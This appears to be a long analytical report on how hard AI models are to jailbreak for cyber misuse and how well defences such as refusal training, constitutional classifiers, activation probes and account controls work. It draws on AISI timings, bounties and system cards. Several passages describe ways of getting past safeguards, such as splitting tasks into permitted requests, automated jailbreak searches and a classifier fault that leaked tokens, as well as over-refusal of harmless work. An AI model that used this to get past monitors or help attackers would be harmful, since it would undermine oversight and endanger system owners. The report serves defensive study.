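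None of the studies timed an attacker either, but their refusal rates allow a rough estimate of how much tools could speed one up. If every attempt has the same independent chance of success and a model refuses with probability r, an attacker needs 1 / (1 − r) attempts on average. At Qwen3-32B's rates, that is 31 attempts in chat and 1.4 when the model has tools and is asked to act. At Claude Opus 4.7's rates in the image tests, it is 4.8 without tools and 3.9 with them. Real attempts are not independent, because some requests fail every time and attackers learn from each refusal. Even so, the effect of tools appears to depend heavily on the model and the test, since they could save an attacker about 30 attempts in the first example and less than one in the second.

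## Timed attempts by expert testers

Refusal rates roughly indicate how many attempts an attacker needs, but not how long it takes to find one that works. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models in partnership with the companies that make them, times how long its own experts take to do this. Some providers also publish how many hours outside testers spent on a new model. These figures are better evidence about speed than incident reports, because the testers record failures as well as successes.

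### AISI's timings

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, confirms Davies's figures of 10 minutes for one leading model and more than seven hours for another released six months later. In both tests, the goal was a universal jailbreak for requests about biological misuse. AISI counts such a jailbreak as successful only if the answers are nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards. Its testers had met that standard on every system they had tried.

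The 40-fold difference reflects two kinds of work. The expert took 10 minutes to find and apply an already public attack on the older model, but seven hours on the newer one because they had to develop a technique. Public attacks evidently no longer sufficed, which is progress, but this doesn't mean that every attacker now needs 40 times as long.

Each figure also seems to come from a single search. If the times are exponentially distributed, as assumed earlier for the Mexican case, one observation per model gives a 95% confidence interval of about 1 to 1,600 for the ratio of the two average times. Davies, who calls time "a pretty rough metric", gives other timings that make a large difference more believable. Among recent models from different providers, some took about 30 minutes and others about five hours.

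The type of request mattered as much as the provider. Davies describes a model that took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other kinds of harm. AISI explains that companies often build extra monitoring models for only one category of request, and that categories with few legitimate uses are easier to block. Hacking has many legitimate uses. Both tests behind the 40-fold figure asked for information about biology, so neither shows how long an agent would refuse to break into a server.

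A test from spring 2026 comes much closer to that situation. According to The Decoder, AISI took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, including multi-step tasks for agents. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that a configuration issue kept AISI from verifying the final version, so the six-hour figure may not apply to the product customers received.

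Six hours for cyber misuse is far longer than the 10 minutes that Davies reported for most harms a few months before. Some of that gap probably reflects new protection against hacking, though the models differ and may come from different companies. The gap is unlikely to be a by-product of GPT-5.5 being a smarter model, because AISI found that models' scores on a science benchmark accounted for only about 10% of the variation in how well they withstood attacks in a public competition on agent security. AISI and Davies both attribute the longer times mainly to the effort companies put into defences, so a newer model will not necessarily take longer to jailbreak.

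### Hours reported in system cards

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, the September successor to Fable 5, describes several tests for cyber misuse that outside firms ran. Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours and sent more than 6,500 requests on tasks in a sealed-off test environment, each of which required a working exploit for a publicly known flaw. It found no universal jailbreak and got no complete exploit from Fable 5.1 alone. Another firm, 10a Labs, sent more than 6,700 prompts and obtained nothing an attacker could use as a weapon.

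Trajectory Labs reported 11 possible breaks. Anthropic judged that one of them was permitted defensive work. In the other ten, the testers had split a task into requests that Anthropic's policy allows, which is the weakness of single-request checks described earlier. Six of these produced no working exploit, and the other four did so only with help from a less capable model. Anthropic expects that weaker models could achieve similar results unaided, which would make the capability gain close to zero, but this is a prediction, not a test result. Counting the four as successes gives one for every 18 or 19 hours of work, whereas Anthropic reports none in 74 hours.

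Four private firms searched for jailbreaks in GPT-6 Astra and found none that met OpenAI's criteria. A jailbreak had to unblock behaviour that OpenAI's policies forbid. OpenAI then checked how much of the model's ability to write exploits remained, so a technique that made the model comply but weakened that ability would rate as less severe. OpenAI's own searches did find jailbreaks that produced help with exploit development.

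Fable 5 was tested for much longer than Trajectory Labs' 74 hours. Anthropic reported at the model's launch that outside testers in a bug bounty had spent more than 1,000 hours on it without finding a universal jailbreak.

| Model | Testers | Type of misuse | Time spent | Universal jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unnamed model | AISI | Biology | 10 minutes | Found, using a public attack |
| Unnamed model, six months newer | AISI | Biology | Over 7 hours | Found, using a new technique |
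| GPT-5.5 | AISI | Cyber, including agent tasks | 6 hours | Found |
| Fable 5 | Bounty participants | Cyber | Over 1,000 hours in total | None |
| Fable 5.1 | Trajectory Labs | Cyber, exploit tasks | About 74 hours | None |

### Fable 5's bounty and the launch-week claim

A day after Anthropic released Fable 5, the hacker known as Pliny the Liberator publicly claimed to have jailbroken it. That claim could be true even if the bounty was useful.

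The claim concerned a different achievement from the bounty, whose testers were looking for a universal jailbreak. A few published answers cannot prove that somebody has one, even if all the answers are genuine and harmful.

Anthropic examined the examples and disputed the claim. SecurityWeek reports that the company concluded some of the outputs had not come from Fable 5 and the rest contained general information from public sources. The outputs that were not from Fable 5 may have come from the older Opus 4.8. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5, most interfaces pass a request to Opus 4.8 when the classifiers flag it, so a user could mistake that model's answer for one from Fable 5.

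If a jailbreak's capability gain is zero, Anthropic's draft severity scale labels it "informational" and scores it no further, however clever the technique. Anthropic also excludes some things that people online call jailbreaks, such as getting Claude to reveal its system prompt (the standing instructions a provider gives a model), which Anthropic publishes itself.

SecurityWeek also notes that the classifiers keep running after someone overcomes the model's refusals. If a person talks the model out of a refusal on a topic the classifiers do not cover, that person's claim to have jailbroken it and Anthropic's claim that its main safeguards held can both be true. Davies describes the same pattern with other launches, where a system card reports strong results for a narrow set of dangerous requests and people soon post toxic answers to requests outside that set.

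Anthropic's rebuttal deserves some caution because the company was judging a claim against its own product. Its wider review of recent usage found no evidence that anyone had got genuinely dangerous content past the safeguards, but such a review can find only what the company's monitoring recognises. In its own card, Anthropic describes breaking the cyber safeguards as "extremely difficult (though not impossible)".

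### What attempts and hours can prove

Even a strong safeguard can fail quickly if people try often enough. Suppose that each attempt has an independent 2% chance of success. The chance that 100 attempts all fail is 0.98^100, or about 13%, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − 0.98^100 ≈ 87%.

A patient person could make 100 attempts in an afternoon. OpenAI therefore tests Astra against attackers who are allowed n attempts, and counts the model as successful only if it withstands all n. If attempts were independent, a model that withstood 98% of single attacks would withstand all 100 only 13% of the time.

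Real attempts depend on one another. Suppose 2% of techniques always work on a model and the rest never do. Someone who picks a technique at random and repeats it 100 times then has a 2% chance of success, the same as after one attempt. An attacker who learns from each refusal may have a better than 87% chance. If the provider bans the account after 20 attempts, the chance of success under the original assumption falls to 33%, at least until the attacker opens another account.

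A similar calculation gives an upper bound on the rate of universal jailbreaks from the 1,000 hours of the Fable 5 bounty. If testers find them at a constant rate of λ per hour, the chance of finding none in 1,000 hours is e^(−1000λ), which equals 5% when λ is about 0.003. The 95% upper bound is therefore about three per 1,000 hours, or one every 334 hours. By the same method, Trajectory Labs' 74 hours give an upper bound of about one every 25 hours.

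These results are good compared with AISI's record. At AISI's pace on GPT-5.5, 1,000 hours would have produced more than 160 universal jailbreaks. The difference is probably due both to Fable 5 being harder to jailbreak and to the bounty participants being less skilled or less well informed than AISI's team.

But 1,000 hours is not much compared with the attention a famous model receives at launch. If the true rate were 0.3 universal jailbreaks per 1,000 hours, a tenth of the upper bound, the bounty would have had a 74% chance of finding nothing. If 5,000 people each spent an hour on the model on its first day, there would be a 78% chance that at least one of them would find a universal jailbreak. An uneventful bounty is therefore compatible with someone finding a genuine universal jailbreak within a day, although nobody has shown that this happened to Fable 5.

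The rate at which testers find jailbreaks varies, and hours from different people are not interchangeable. Testers usually start with what they already know, so successes may come early or not for a long time. A partial success can speed up later attempts. If a search takes an expert seven hours, 1,000 separate one-hour sessions by people who share no notes may produce nothing, while ten experts who work for 100 hours each may produce several jailbreaks. A bounty also counts only what participants report, and some may prefer to keep a good technique to themselves. After launch, the provider changes the safeguards and new people join the search, so the rate measured beforehand no longer applies.

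### How attackers' conditions differ

AISI's experts had help that no outsider gets. OpenAI gave them prototypes of its safeguards, versions of its models without some of the guardrails, its internal policy on biological misuse and the reasoning of the models that monitor conversations. It also switched off certain protections and account penalties during the tests so the testers could study one part of the system at a time. An equally skilled outsider would have to work out much of this by trial and error and could lose an account while trying.

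Expert times probably understate how long such an outsider would need, but nobody has published a controlled comparison showing by how much. The tests on Astra offer a hint, because OpenAI's internal team had more access than the four outside firms and found jailbreaks that the firms missed. The team also had a great deal of computing power, so access may explain only part of the difference.

AISI expects a novice to take far longer than seven hours to develop an attack like the one its expert found. Most novices would not try, because they can look for a published one instead. Hall (2026), in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11*, counted 11 previously known jailbreaks that worked on Fable 5 on its first day, compared with 91 on Opus 4.8. The count does not show how much harm each technique allows, and it is compatible with the bounty result if all 11 were narrow. But it suggests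 that fewer old techniques carry over to new models, which limits the attacker's quickest option.

When attacks are automated, a jailbreak that is hard to find doesn't necessarily take much human labour. OpenAI spent more than 700,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip, converted to a standard chip model) on an automatic search for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6. For Astra, it measured about 200,000 GPU-hours in one part of its testing, counting only the computing done by the model under attack. A cluster of 1,000 chips could do that much computing in a little over eight days, with hardly any human labour. Few criminals could afford a search on this scale, but a state could. AISI announced in February 2026 that it had also automated the discovery of universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

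Anthropic's internal test uses a language model in place of a human tester. The attacking model can call the protected model up to 400 times per task, is notified when it is blocked, and can return to an earlier point in the conversation and try something else. An attack counts as successful only if an automatic check confirms the harmful result, such as stolen data leaving the test machine. Fable 5.1 withstood these attacks about as well as Fable 5. An automated attacker from the security company Gray Swan got useful information from Fable 5.1 on two of 200 harmful or dual-use questions, and it got no working exploits in 24 scenarios with flawed code.

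For attackers like these, the number of requests is a more useful measure than hours. Running a machine overnight costs little, but every request passes through the provider's classifiers and adds to the account's record. If a safeguard forces an attacker to send thousands of suspicious requests, the provider has thousands of chances to notice the attack, whether the requests arrive over a month or in an hour.

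The experts timed by AISI also face a harder task than many intruders do. AISI measures how long testers take to find a technique that works across a whole class of requests and keeps the answers accurate. The intruder in Mexico needed Claude's help only with the task at hand, and was inside a government server within 40 minutes of the first refusal. A model that takes experts six hours to jailbreak universally may still comply with a single ambiguous request in minutes, particularly when the request looks like ordinary security work.

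## Tests of defences in the model and its classifiers

Developers can make a model harder to misuse by training it to refuse harmful requests when it acts as an agent, or by keeping attack material out of its training data. They can also add classifiers around the model. The most thorough tests of classifiers were done in chat, mostly with questions about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, so their headline figures are weaker evidence about agents and hacking than they seem.

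### Refusal training on agent tasks

Training a model to be a better agent can weaken its refusals. *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning* (2025) found that after further training on agent tasks, a model tended to open its replies to harmful web-browsing requests with words that start the task. This is the same weakness in the first few tokens that Qi and colleagues described. To counter it, the researchers began each reply of a retrained Llama-3.1-8B with "I can't", and the agent refused every harmful task in one test set. Replies to harmless tasks begin the same way, so a developer using this method would have to check how many of those tasks the agent still completed.

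*Learning When to Act or Refuse* (Agarwal, Siyan and colleagues at Microsoft Research, 2026) builds refusal into the agent's working cycle. At each step, the agent writes a plan, may add a short safety check, and then either calls a tool or ends the task by calling a "refuse" tool. In training, the agent attempts each task four times. A second model compares all six pairs of attempts and picks the safer and more appropriate one in each pair, and training makes attempts like the winners more likely. The second model reads the tool calls as well as the closing message, so training gives little reward for doing harm and then refusing politely.

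The researchers trained four open models this way and tested them on AgentHarm, which was not in the training data.

| Model | Harmful tasks refused, before and after | Harmless tasks refused, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 74% → 87% | 13% → 15% |
| Qwen3-4B | 86% → 89% | 13% → 23% |
| Phi-4 | 94% → 88% | 43% → 19% |
| Qwen3-30B | 98% → 98% | 34% → 39% |

Only Qwen2.5-7B became much more likely to refuse harmful tasks. Phi-4, which had been refusing nearly half of the harmless tasks, became more useful and somewhat less safe. The gain for Qwen2.5-7B is uncertain because its refusal rate for harmful tasks ranged from 75% to 94% when the researchers repeated the training six times. The lowest rate was only one point higher than before training. Training also made Qwen2.5-7B write about 50% more text per turn, which makes it more expensive to run, whereas Qwen3-4B wrote about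 a quarter as much as before.

The separate safety check seems to matter, since the trained Qwen2.5-7B refused only 59% of harmful tasks without it. Ri and colleagues found that reasoning alone did little for safety, so the benefit may come from rewarding a model for making the check and acting on it. But the check is only text, as Agarwal and colleagues point out, and the model can still act against it.

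Agarwal and colleagues also gave GPT-4o and GPT-5 the refuse tool and the new instructions without any training. GPT-4o then refused 92% of harmful tasks and GPT-5 refused 91%, up from zero for both. Refusals of harmless tasks also rose from zero, to 19% and 24% respectively. The rise in refusals of harmful tasks overstates the improvement, especially for GPT-5. On a scale from 0 to 1 for how much of the harmful task the agent completed, GPT-5's score fell only from 0.11 to 0.06. Before the change, it was presumably already failing or declining most of the tasks in ways that the test did not count as refusals. GPT-4o's score fell further, from 0.31 to 0.07.

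### Restating the original request

Repeating the original request requires far fewer resources and no training. Takehi and colleagues did this in their image tests. When a model that had used at least one tool produced its final answer, they discarded that answer, showed the model the original image and question again, and asked for a new answer with the tools switched off. The added text did not mention safety.

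The repair reduced failures to refuse by 7.6% on average. Takehi and colleagues call it partial, which suggests that the figure is relative. If so, the average failure rate with tools fell from 38.0% to about 35.1%, reversing roughly half of the increase caused by the tools. Some of this may come from the second attempt itself, since a model that answers twice has two chances to refuse. A control group that answered again without seeing the request would show whether it does.

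This defence requires the model to process a long prompt one more time. Takehi and colleagues did not measure whether the second answers were less useful on harmless requests. A bigger problem for a coding agent is that the reminder arrives just before the final answer, when the agent may already have copied the database. A developer would have to restate the request before each risky tool call, which the researchers did not test.

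### False alarms when harm is rare

A provider can check its traffic with a classifier instead of changing what the model does. But because nearly all of the traffic is harmless, even an accurate classifier can raise mostly false alarms. Suppose that 100 of a million requests are harmful, and that a classifier catches 99% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It raises 99 correct alarms and 9,999 false ones, so about one alarm in 102 is correct. For half of the alarms to be correct, the classifier could flag only about one harmless request in 10,000.

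False alarms are more common in security work because harmless requests look so much like harmful ones. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind used Gemini 2.5 Flash as a classifier for hacking requests. It wrongly flagged 0.3% of ordinary coding prompts but 14.1% of harmless prompts about security, such as a request to explain a famous breach. A classifier they designed, which needs less compute, wrongly flagged 0.7% of the coding prompts and 6.7% of the security prompts.

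If 5% of the million requests were legitimate security work, that cheaper classifier would raise about 10,000 false alarms, and a third of them would interrupt that work. At a company that does only security work, it would flag one request in 15. Human reviewers cannot easily clear these alarms because, like the classifier, they seldom know whether a tester has the server owner's permission.

False positives are a bigger problem for agents because one session contains many steps. If a classifier wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless steps, and its errors are independent, it will interrupt 26% of harmless 300-step sessions. The false positive rate per request is therefore a poor measure of how often an agent's user will be interrupted.

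### Constitutional Classifiers in chat

Anthropic's best-known defence starts from a written list of permitted and restricted content, which the company calls a constitution. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how a language model without refusal training uses the list to write example requests and answers of both kinds. Translation and paraphrase then produce more examples. These are used to train an input classifier and an output classifier, which scores the answer as each token appears and can stop it midway. When the rules change, Anthropic can generate new examples and retrain the classifiers.

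Anthropic tested two versions of its classifiers, and their results are easily confused. In the test of the first, a prototype, around 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours trying to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, for rewards of up to $15,000. No report answered all ten with even half the detail of an unprotected model. The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, too much for a commercial product.

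The second version was much more practical, but its published test used automated attacks and covered only chemical weapons. Claude 3.5 Sonnet blocked 14% of the jailbreak attempts without the classifiers and 95% with them. In a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations, the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. The rate rose more for harmless chemistry questions. The classifiers also required 23.7% more computation. The improved method refused about 1.7% of traffic when applied to the prototype's broader rules.

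People did break a system of this kind in a separate public challenge with 339 participants and more than 300,000 chats. HackerOne's *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* reports that four teams passed all eight levels and shared $55,000. One team used a universal jailbreak and another used a borderline-universal one.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, January 2026), the successor, made three changes. A single "exchange" classifier now checks each answer together with the request that led to it, since some answers look harmful only in that context. A lightweight first stage screens all traffic and passes suspicious exchanges to a better classifier, so the first stage's false alarms use extra computing time but don't reach the user. In the final system, the first stage is a probe, a very small classifier that uses the numbers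 the model computes internally while it writes.

The table compares the tested versions, again only on questions about weapons of mass destruction. A serious break is an attack that got at least six of eight questions answered with at least half the detail an unprotected model gives.

| System | Computing cost (older design = 100) | Serious breaks / attempts | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
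| Older design | 100 | 13 / 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 / 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 27.8 | 5 / 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Two stages with probe | 3.5 | 1 / 198,000 | 0.050% |

The saving in computing is large and convincing. Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the remaining computing overhead at about 1% of what it takes to run the model. The probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, and the system as a whole refuses 0.05%, so the second stage lets through more than 99 of every 100 exchanges the probe sends it.

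The gain in robustness is less certain because serious breaks were so rare. If the final system were as easy to break as the two-stage version before it, testers would have had about a 48% chance of finding at most one serious break in 198,000 attempts. If it were as easy to break as the older design, the chance would have been about 12%. These figures assume that breaks occur independently at a constant rate. Testers found no universal jailbreak in 1,736 hours on the final system, but experts working outside the bounty found some for the two-stage version, with a lot of effort and automated tools.

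The size of the drop in refusals also depends on the baseline. Anthropic reports an 87% reduction, from 0.38% in the 2025 paper to 0.05%. In Cunningham and colleagues' side-by-side comparison, the older design had a refusal rate of 0.073%, so the reduction is about a third. Two of the intermediate systems had lower refusal rates than the final one. All of these rates are low enough for a commercial chatbot.

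Sharma and colleagues' results probably would not carry over to coding agents. Few people have a legitimate reason to ask how to make a chemical weapon, so a classifier can block that subject without annoying many users. Harmful and harmless requests about hacking are not so easily separated, which is one reason Fable 5's classifiers for hacking have a safety margin. Sharma and colleagues say that their test in a chatbot does not settle whether the results hold in other settings.

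### Probes for hacking requests

Probes add little computation because they reuse activations the model has already computed. For a mid-sized open model, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a simple probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a separate small language model needs about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many. A provider can therefore run a probe on all traffic.

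Kramár and colleagues built probes to detect hacking requests sent to Gemini, and their findings informed the probes Google has since deployed. These probes read only the user's prompts and conversations, not an agent's actions. The probe they chose for further study missed 8.6% of plain harmful requests. Gemini 2.5 Flash, used as a classifier, missed the same share but cost more than 10,000 times as much. When they sent Gemini 2.5 Flash the 8% of prompts for which the probe's result was least certain, the combination made fewer weighted errors than either did alone, though the margins of error were wide.

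The same probe missed 42% of harmful requests that another model had rewritten to look innocent, while Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 21%. Kramár and colleagues say their techniques do not much reduce the success of attackers who adapt.

The best test so far of a probe on agents is *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, published in November 2026 by the company Reflection AI. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on more than a million labelled passages from agent sessions. They labelled each request, action or explanation separately, whereas earlier work often gave one label to a whole conversation or turn. The probe could therefore learn to raise its score at a harmful request and lower it again if the agent refused. It also carries a running memory from token to token, which helps it detect a harmful purpose that emerges slowly.

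They set the alarm threshold so that the probe would flag at most 5% of a set of difficult harmless sessions. On new sessions, it caught 93.1% of the harmful passages, compared with 72.7% for Kimi K3, a large language model that read the text instead. The probe flagged 5.44% of the harmless sessions in the test set, but only 0.56% of 3,217 ordinary coding sessions. At the latter rate, a million ordinary sessions with 100 harmful ones among them would produce about 5,600 false alarms and at most 100 correct ones.

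The detection rate on real traffic may be lower than 93.1%, because the test left out ambiguous passages, which are common in dual-use work. A language model labelled the passages by answering a set of policy questions, and the researchers excluded a passage from both training and scoring when the answers did not settle whether it was harmful. The probe's lead was also limited to agent sessions. On single security requests, at the same setting, it caught 79% of harmful requests and flagged 5.7% of harmless ones, while Kimi K3 caught 76% and flagged 2.9%. A provider might reasonably choose a different monitor for chat than for agents.

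With 64 users at once, running the probe on the model's four chips reduced the model's output by 4.8% and raised the typical wait for the first word from 288 to 385 milliseconds. Running it on a separate fifth chip reduced output by only 0.6%, but the provider then has to pay for 25% more chips.

Alfano and colleagues also replayed attacks that had already succeeded against their model. Without the probe, 8.27% of all attempts had succeeded. With it, 0.56% would have succeeded, counting an attack as blocked if the probe flagged it by the end of the response. The number of harmful behaviours for which at least one attack worked fell from 77 to 16, out of 88. This count is closer to what a persistent attacker would face, since they need only one attack that works. However, the attacks were recorded without the probe, so the attacker had no chance to work around it.

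### Removing attack material from training

Classifiers and probes run on the provider's computers, so they offer no protection once a company publishes a model's weights (its parameters), because anyone can then run the model without them. What a model never learned is harder to recover, and the Chinese company Moonshot tried to take advantage of this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model it announced in October 2026. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that the announcement came amid growing fear of AI-assisted hacking.

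Moonshot cut hacking data from the model's training before it released the weights, according to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. The model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%, which doubled its failure rate. Its predecessor had scored 33%, so the filtering removed about a sixth of the improvement between the two models. An attacker who switched from the predecessor to the filtered model would still gain a great deal.

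One likely reason is that hacking draws on the same skills as ordinary programming. A model that can read unfamiliar code, find a fault and fix it has many of the skills needed to exploit it, and a company that wants to sell a coding agent cannot remove those skills. Someone with the weights could also train the model further on public material about hacking. The most important measure of the defence is how much of the lost ability this training would restore, and at what price.

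Filtering produces no false alarms, but it makes the model less helpful to everyone, including a tester who needs to show that a flaw is real. The evidence is also thin. Maier (2026) notes in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot reported its figures in a launch post, not a technical report, and that nobody outside the company could check them until the weights came out. Moonshot promised to release the weights by November 4, and anyone who has them can rerun the test.

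### Attackers who adapt

Defences tested only against fixed attacks have often failed against attackers who adapt. In a fair test, therefore, attackers have access to the finished defence, can find out what it blocks and try new approaches, and have enough time and money to make the effort worthwhile.

Testing with a weak attacker can make defences look much better than they are. Alfano and colleagues ran two automated attackers against the same model with the same defences, giving each attacker 100 harmful goals and up to 256 queries per goal. The simpler attacker succeeded on 54 goals. The other, which could build on partial progress and abandon approaches that failed, succeeded on 84.

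Sharma and colleagues came close to a fair test with their prototype. They described the system's design to the participants, told them which of their answers had counted and let most of them try once more. But they began paying once an answer had half the detail of an unprotected one, so the participants had less reason to look for anything stronger. Many of the best reports also relied more on weaknesses in the automatic grading than in the classifiers. One apparent universal jailbreak relied on a software fault that released up to 128 tokens of an answer after the classifier had flagged it. A test of the classifier alone would have missed this fault, which a real attacker could have used.

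Testers have to measure false positives on the same version of the defence, and at the same threshold, as they measure attacks. Otherwise a company can report the robustness of a version that refuses 44% of its traffic alongside the low refusal rate of a different version. For a defence against hacking, the harmless traffic in the test has to include security professionals at work, because an average over all users would hide most of the harm that false positives do to them.

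A test of an agent should also give the attackers working tools and count completed actions. An alarm raised after the agent has deleted the files is too late to prevent the damage, even if it comes before the agent finishes its reply. A fair test of an open-weight model would let the attackers retrain it.

No defence described here has by itself protected an agent in a test against attackers who could adapt. The human attackers who could adapt to Anthropic's classifiers worked in chat, and the agent results come from fixed test sets or replayed attacks. The closest tests on agents are of whole products, such as the 74 hours that Trajectory Labs spent on Fable 5.1, but these cannot show how much each layer of defence contributed.

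## Controls outside the model: accounts, verified users and permissions

Some controls work even when neither the model nor a classifier recognises an attack. A company can run a coding agent in a sandbox, a closed-off part of a computer that limits which files and networks the agent can reach. It can also require a person to approve risky commands. A provider can check who its users are and close accounts. Which of these help depends mainly on who controls the agent.

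### The attacker as user

When the user is the attacker, as in the Mexican case, the agent usually runs on a machine the attacker controls. The attacker can switch off the sandbox and will approve every command. Protection then depends on the provider, which runs the model on its own computers, and on the intended victim, which controls the systems under attack.

When an outsider manipulates a company's agent, for example through hidden text in a web page, the company still administers the machine the agent runs on. The agent can't leave a well-built sandbox even if it follows the outsider's instructions, and an employee can reject a strange command. Checking the company's identity doesn't help, because the company is a genuine customer.

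A dishonest employee is also a malicious user, but works on the employer's machine. The company's limits still hold as long as the employee can't change them.

| Control | Who applies it | Against a malicious user | Against an outsider who manipulates a company's agent | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review across sessions | Provider | Helps if the provider can link the requests | May reveal a change in behaviour | Measured in tests; attackers can often evade it |
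| Account bans | Provider | End the use of one account | Hit the company, not the attacker | Counts of bans, but not of harm prevented |
| Vetted access | Provider | Keeps the most dangerous help from unvetted users | None; a less restricted agent may do more damage | Measured effect on refusals, but not on misuse |
| Sandboxes, minimal permissions, approvals | Deployer | None on the attacker's own machine | Limit what the agent can do | Judgement |
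| Separate credentials and logs | Deployer | None on the attacker's own machine | Limit what the agent can give away, and record it | Judgement, supported by incidents |
| Patching, credential rotation, network separation, detection | Intended victim | Help whichever model the attacker uses | Limit how far the attacker gets | Judgement, supported by incidents |

### Review across sessions

A provider can infer very little from one suspicious request. Suppose that one user in 1,000 is malicious, and that malicious users are twice as likely as honest ones to make a certain request. When a user makes that request, the odds that they are malicious rise from 1:999 to 2:999, a probability of about 0.2%. A provider that blocked everyone who made the request would block about 500 honest users for each malicious one.

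If the same user takes ten steps of this kind, and the steps are independent, the odds double ten times:

(1 / 999) × 2¹⁰ = 1,024 / 999, a probability of 1,024 / 2,023 ≈ 51%.

Together, the ten weak signals raise the chance that the user is misusing the model from negligible to about even. That is a good reason for a person to review the account, but a poor reason to ban it automatically, since about half of the users with such a record would be innocent.

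Real steps are seldom independent, because a hired penetration tester may take all ten in an ordinary day. Suppose one user in 1,000 is malicious and one in 100 is a legitimate tester who works exactly as an attacker would. However many steps the provider sees, only about 9% of the users who work this way are malicious (0.001 / (0.001 + 0.01)). The provider can learn from a longer history that someone is breaking into systems, but not whether the owners agreed to it.

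The provider also has to know that the ten steps belong together. If they appear to come from ten unrelated users, each one remains at 0.2%. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) found that a monitor reading across many conversations reduces misuse but that attackers can often still evade it. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) concludes that effective review also needs something like a reliable way to link identities or a cost for creating new ones.

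Some signals that reviewers used to rely on have also lost value. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) examined 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. The least skilled attackers used about 16 distinct techniques on average and the most skilled about 20, so counting techniques hardly separates them. Whether they used Claude Code, a chat window or the API didn't separate them either. A more lasting sign of danger was software the attacker had built around the model to link the stages of an attack with little human input.

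Anthropic rated 33% of these attackers as medium risk or higher in the first half of the period and 56% in the second. The figures cover only attackers whom Anthropic caught and could describe in detail, so part of the rise may come from changes in what it could detect.

### Account bans

Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) reports 11.4 million banned accounts for January to June 2026, almost eight times the 1.45 million Anthropic reported for the previous six months. Neither total is a good measure of hacking, because Anthropic also bans people for breaking its terms of service or signing up from a country it doesn't serve.

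Appeals give a rough idea of how many legitimate users lose their accounts. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans, which is 10.6% of the appeals but only 0.4% of all bans. If unappealed bans were wrong as often as appealed ones, about 1.2 million people would have lost their accounts by mistake. The true number is probably lower, since people with a good case have more reason to appeal, but it is likely above 42,000.

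Bans also tend to come late. The attacker in Mexico was still active after seven weeks. Anthropic's September threat report describes attacks that did serious harm much faster. Criminals whom Anthropic links to the ShinyHunters extortion group took about three hours to get from one stolen developer credential to full control of a victim's cloud systems. In another breach, they went from first access to bulk theft within hours. Even a ban the next morning, which would be quick by the standards of the known cases, would have come too late for those victims.

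Banning an account works better against a long campaign, where it can protect later targets, at least until the attacker finds another account. Bans are awkward against stolen access because closing the account also cuts off the customer who owns it. One ShinyHunters attacker used an AI key stolen from a victim for about three weeks.

### Vetted access for security workers

Tighter safeguards hurt the people who defend computer systems. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many of them face high refusal rates across the leading models. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) proposed giving defenders more access than everyone else. A provider, or an independent body acting for it, would check an organisation's legal status, its security practices and sometimes the backgrounds of individual staff. It could limit access to one project or, for the riskiest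 models, to secured terminals in controlled buildings.

Anthropic and OpenAI now both run programmes of this kind. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) began in April and gave partners such as Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that the company did not release to the public. In October, Anthropic moved the project's members into the highest tier of its broader *Cyber Verification Program* (2026). OpenAI has made its Trusted Access for Cyber part of Daybreak, a product line with two tiers.

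| Tier | Who can apply | Work it covers | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming flaws | Identity check; access keys replaced at least weekly, and no long-lived keys from December 15, 2026 |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations, up to 75 users | Authorised penetration testing and exploit development | Proof of expertise, background checks, company-controlled devices |
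| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations, up to 25 users | Authorised tests of systems such as power grids | In-depth review with the US government |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | Code review, malware analysis, incident response | Identity and trust checks |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Businesses | Advanced authorised testing and vulnerability research | Separate approval for the newest specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber |

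Both companies limit how members can use their access. Members may not pass it on to customers, although Anthropic can separately approve some services. On business accounts, an administrator has to turn it on for particular staff or projects. Anthropic also stores members' data to look for misuse, with some exemptions, and bans extortion and denial-of-service attacks in every tier. These terms limit how many accounts are worth stealing and give the provider a record to review if one is stolen.

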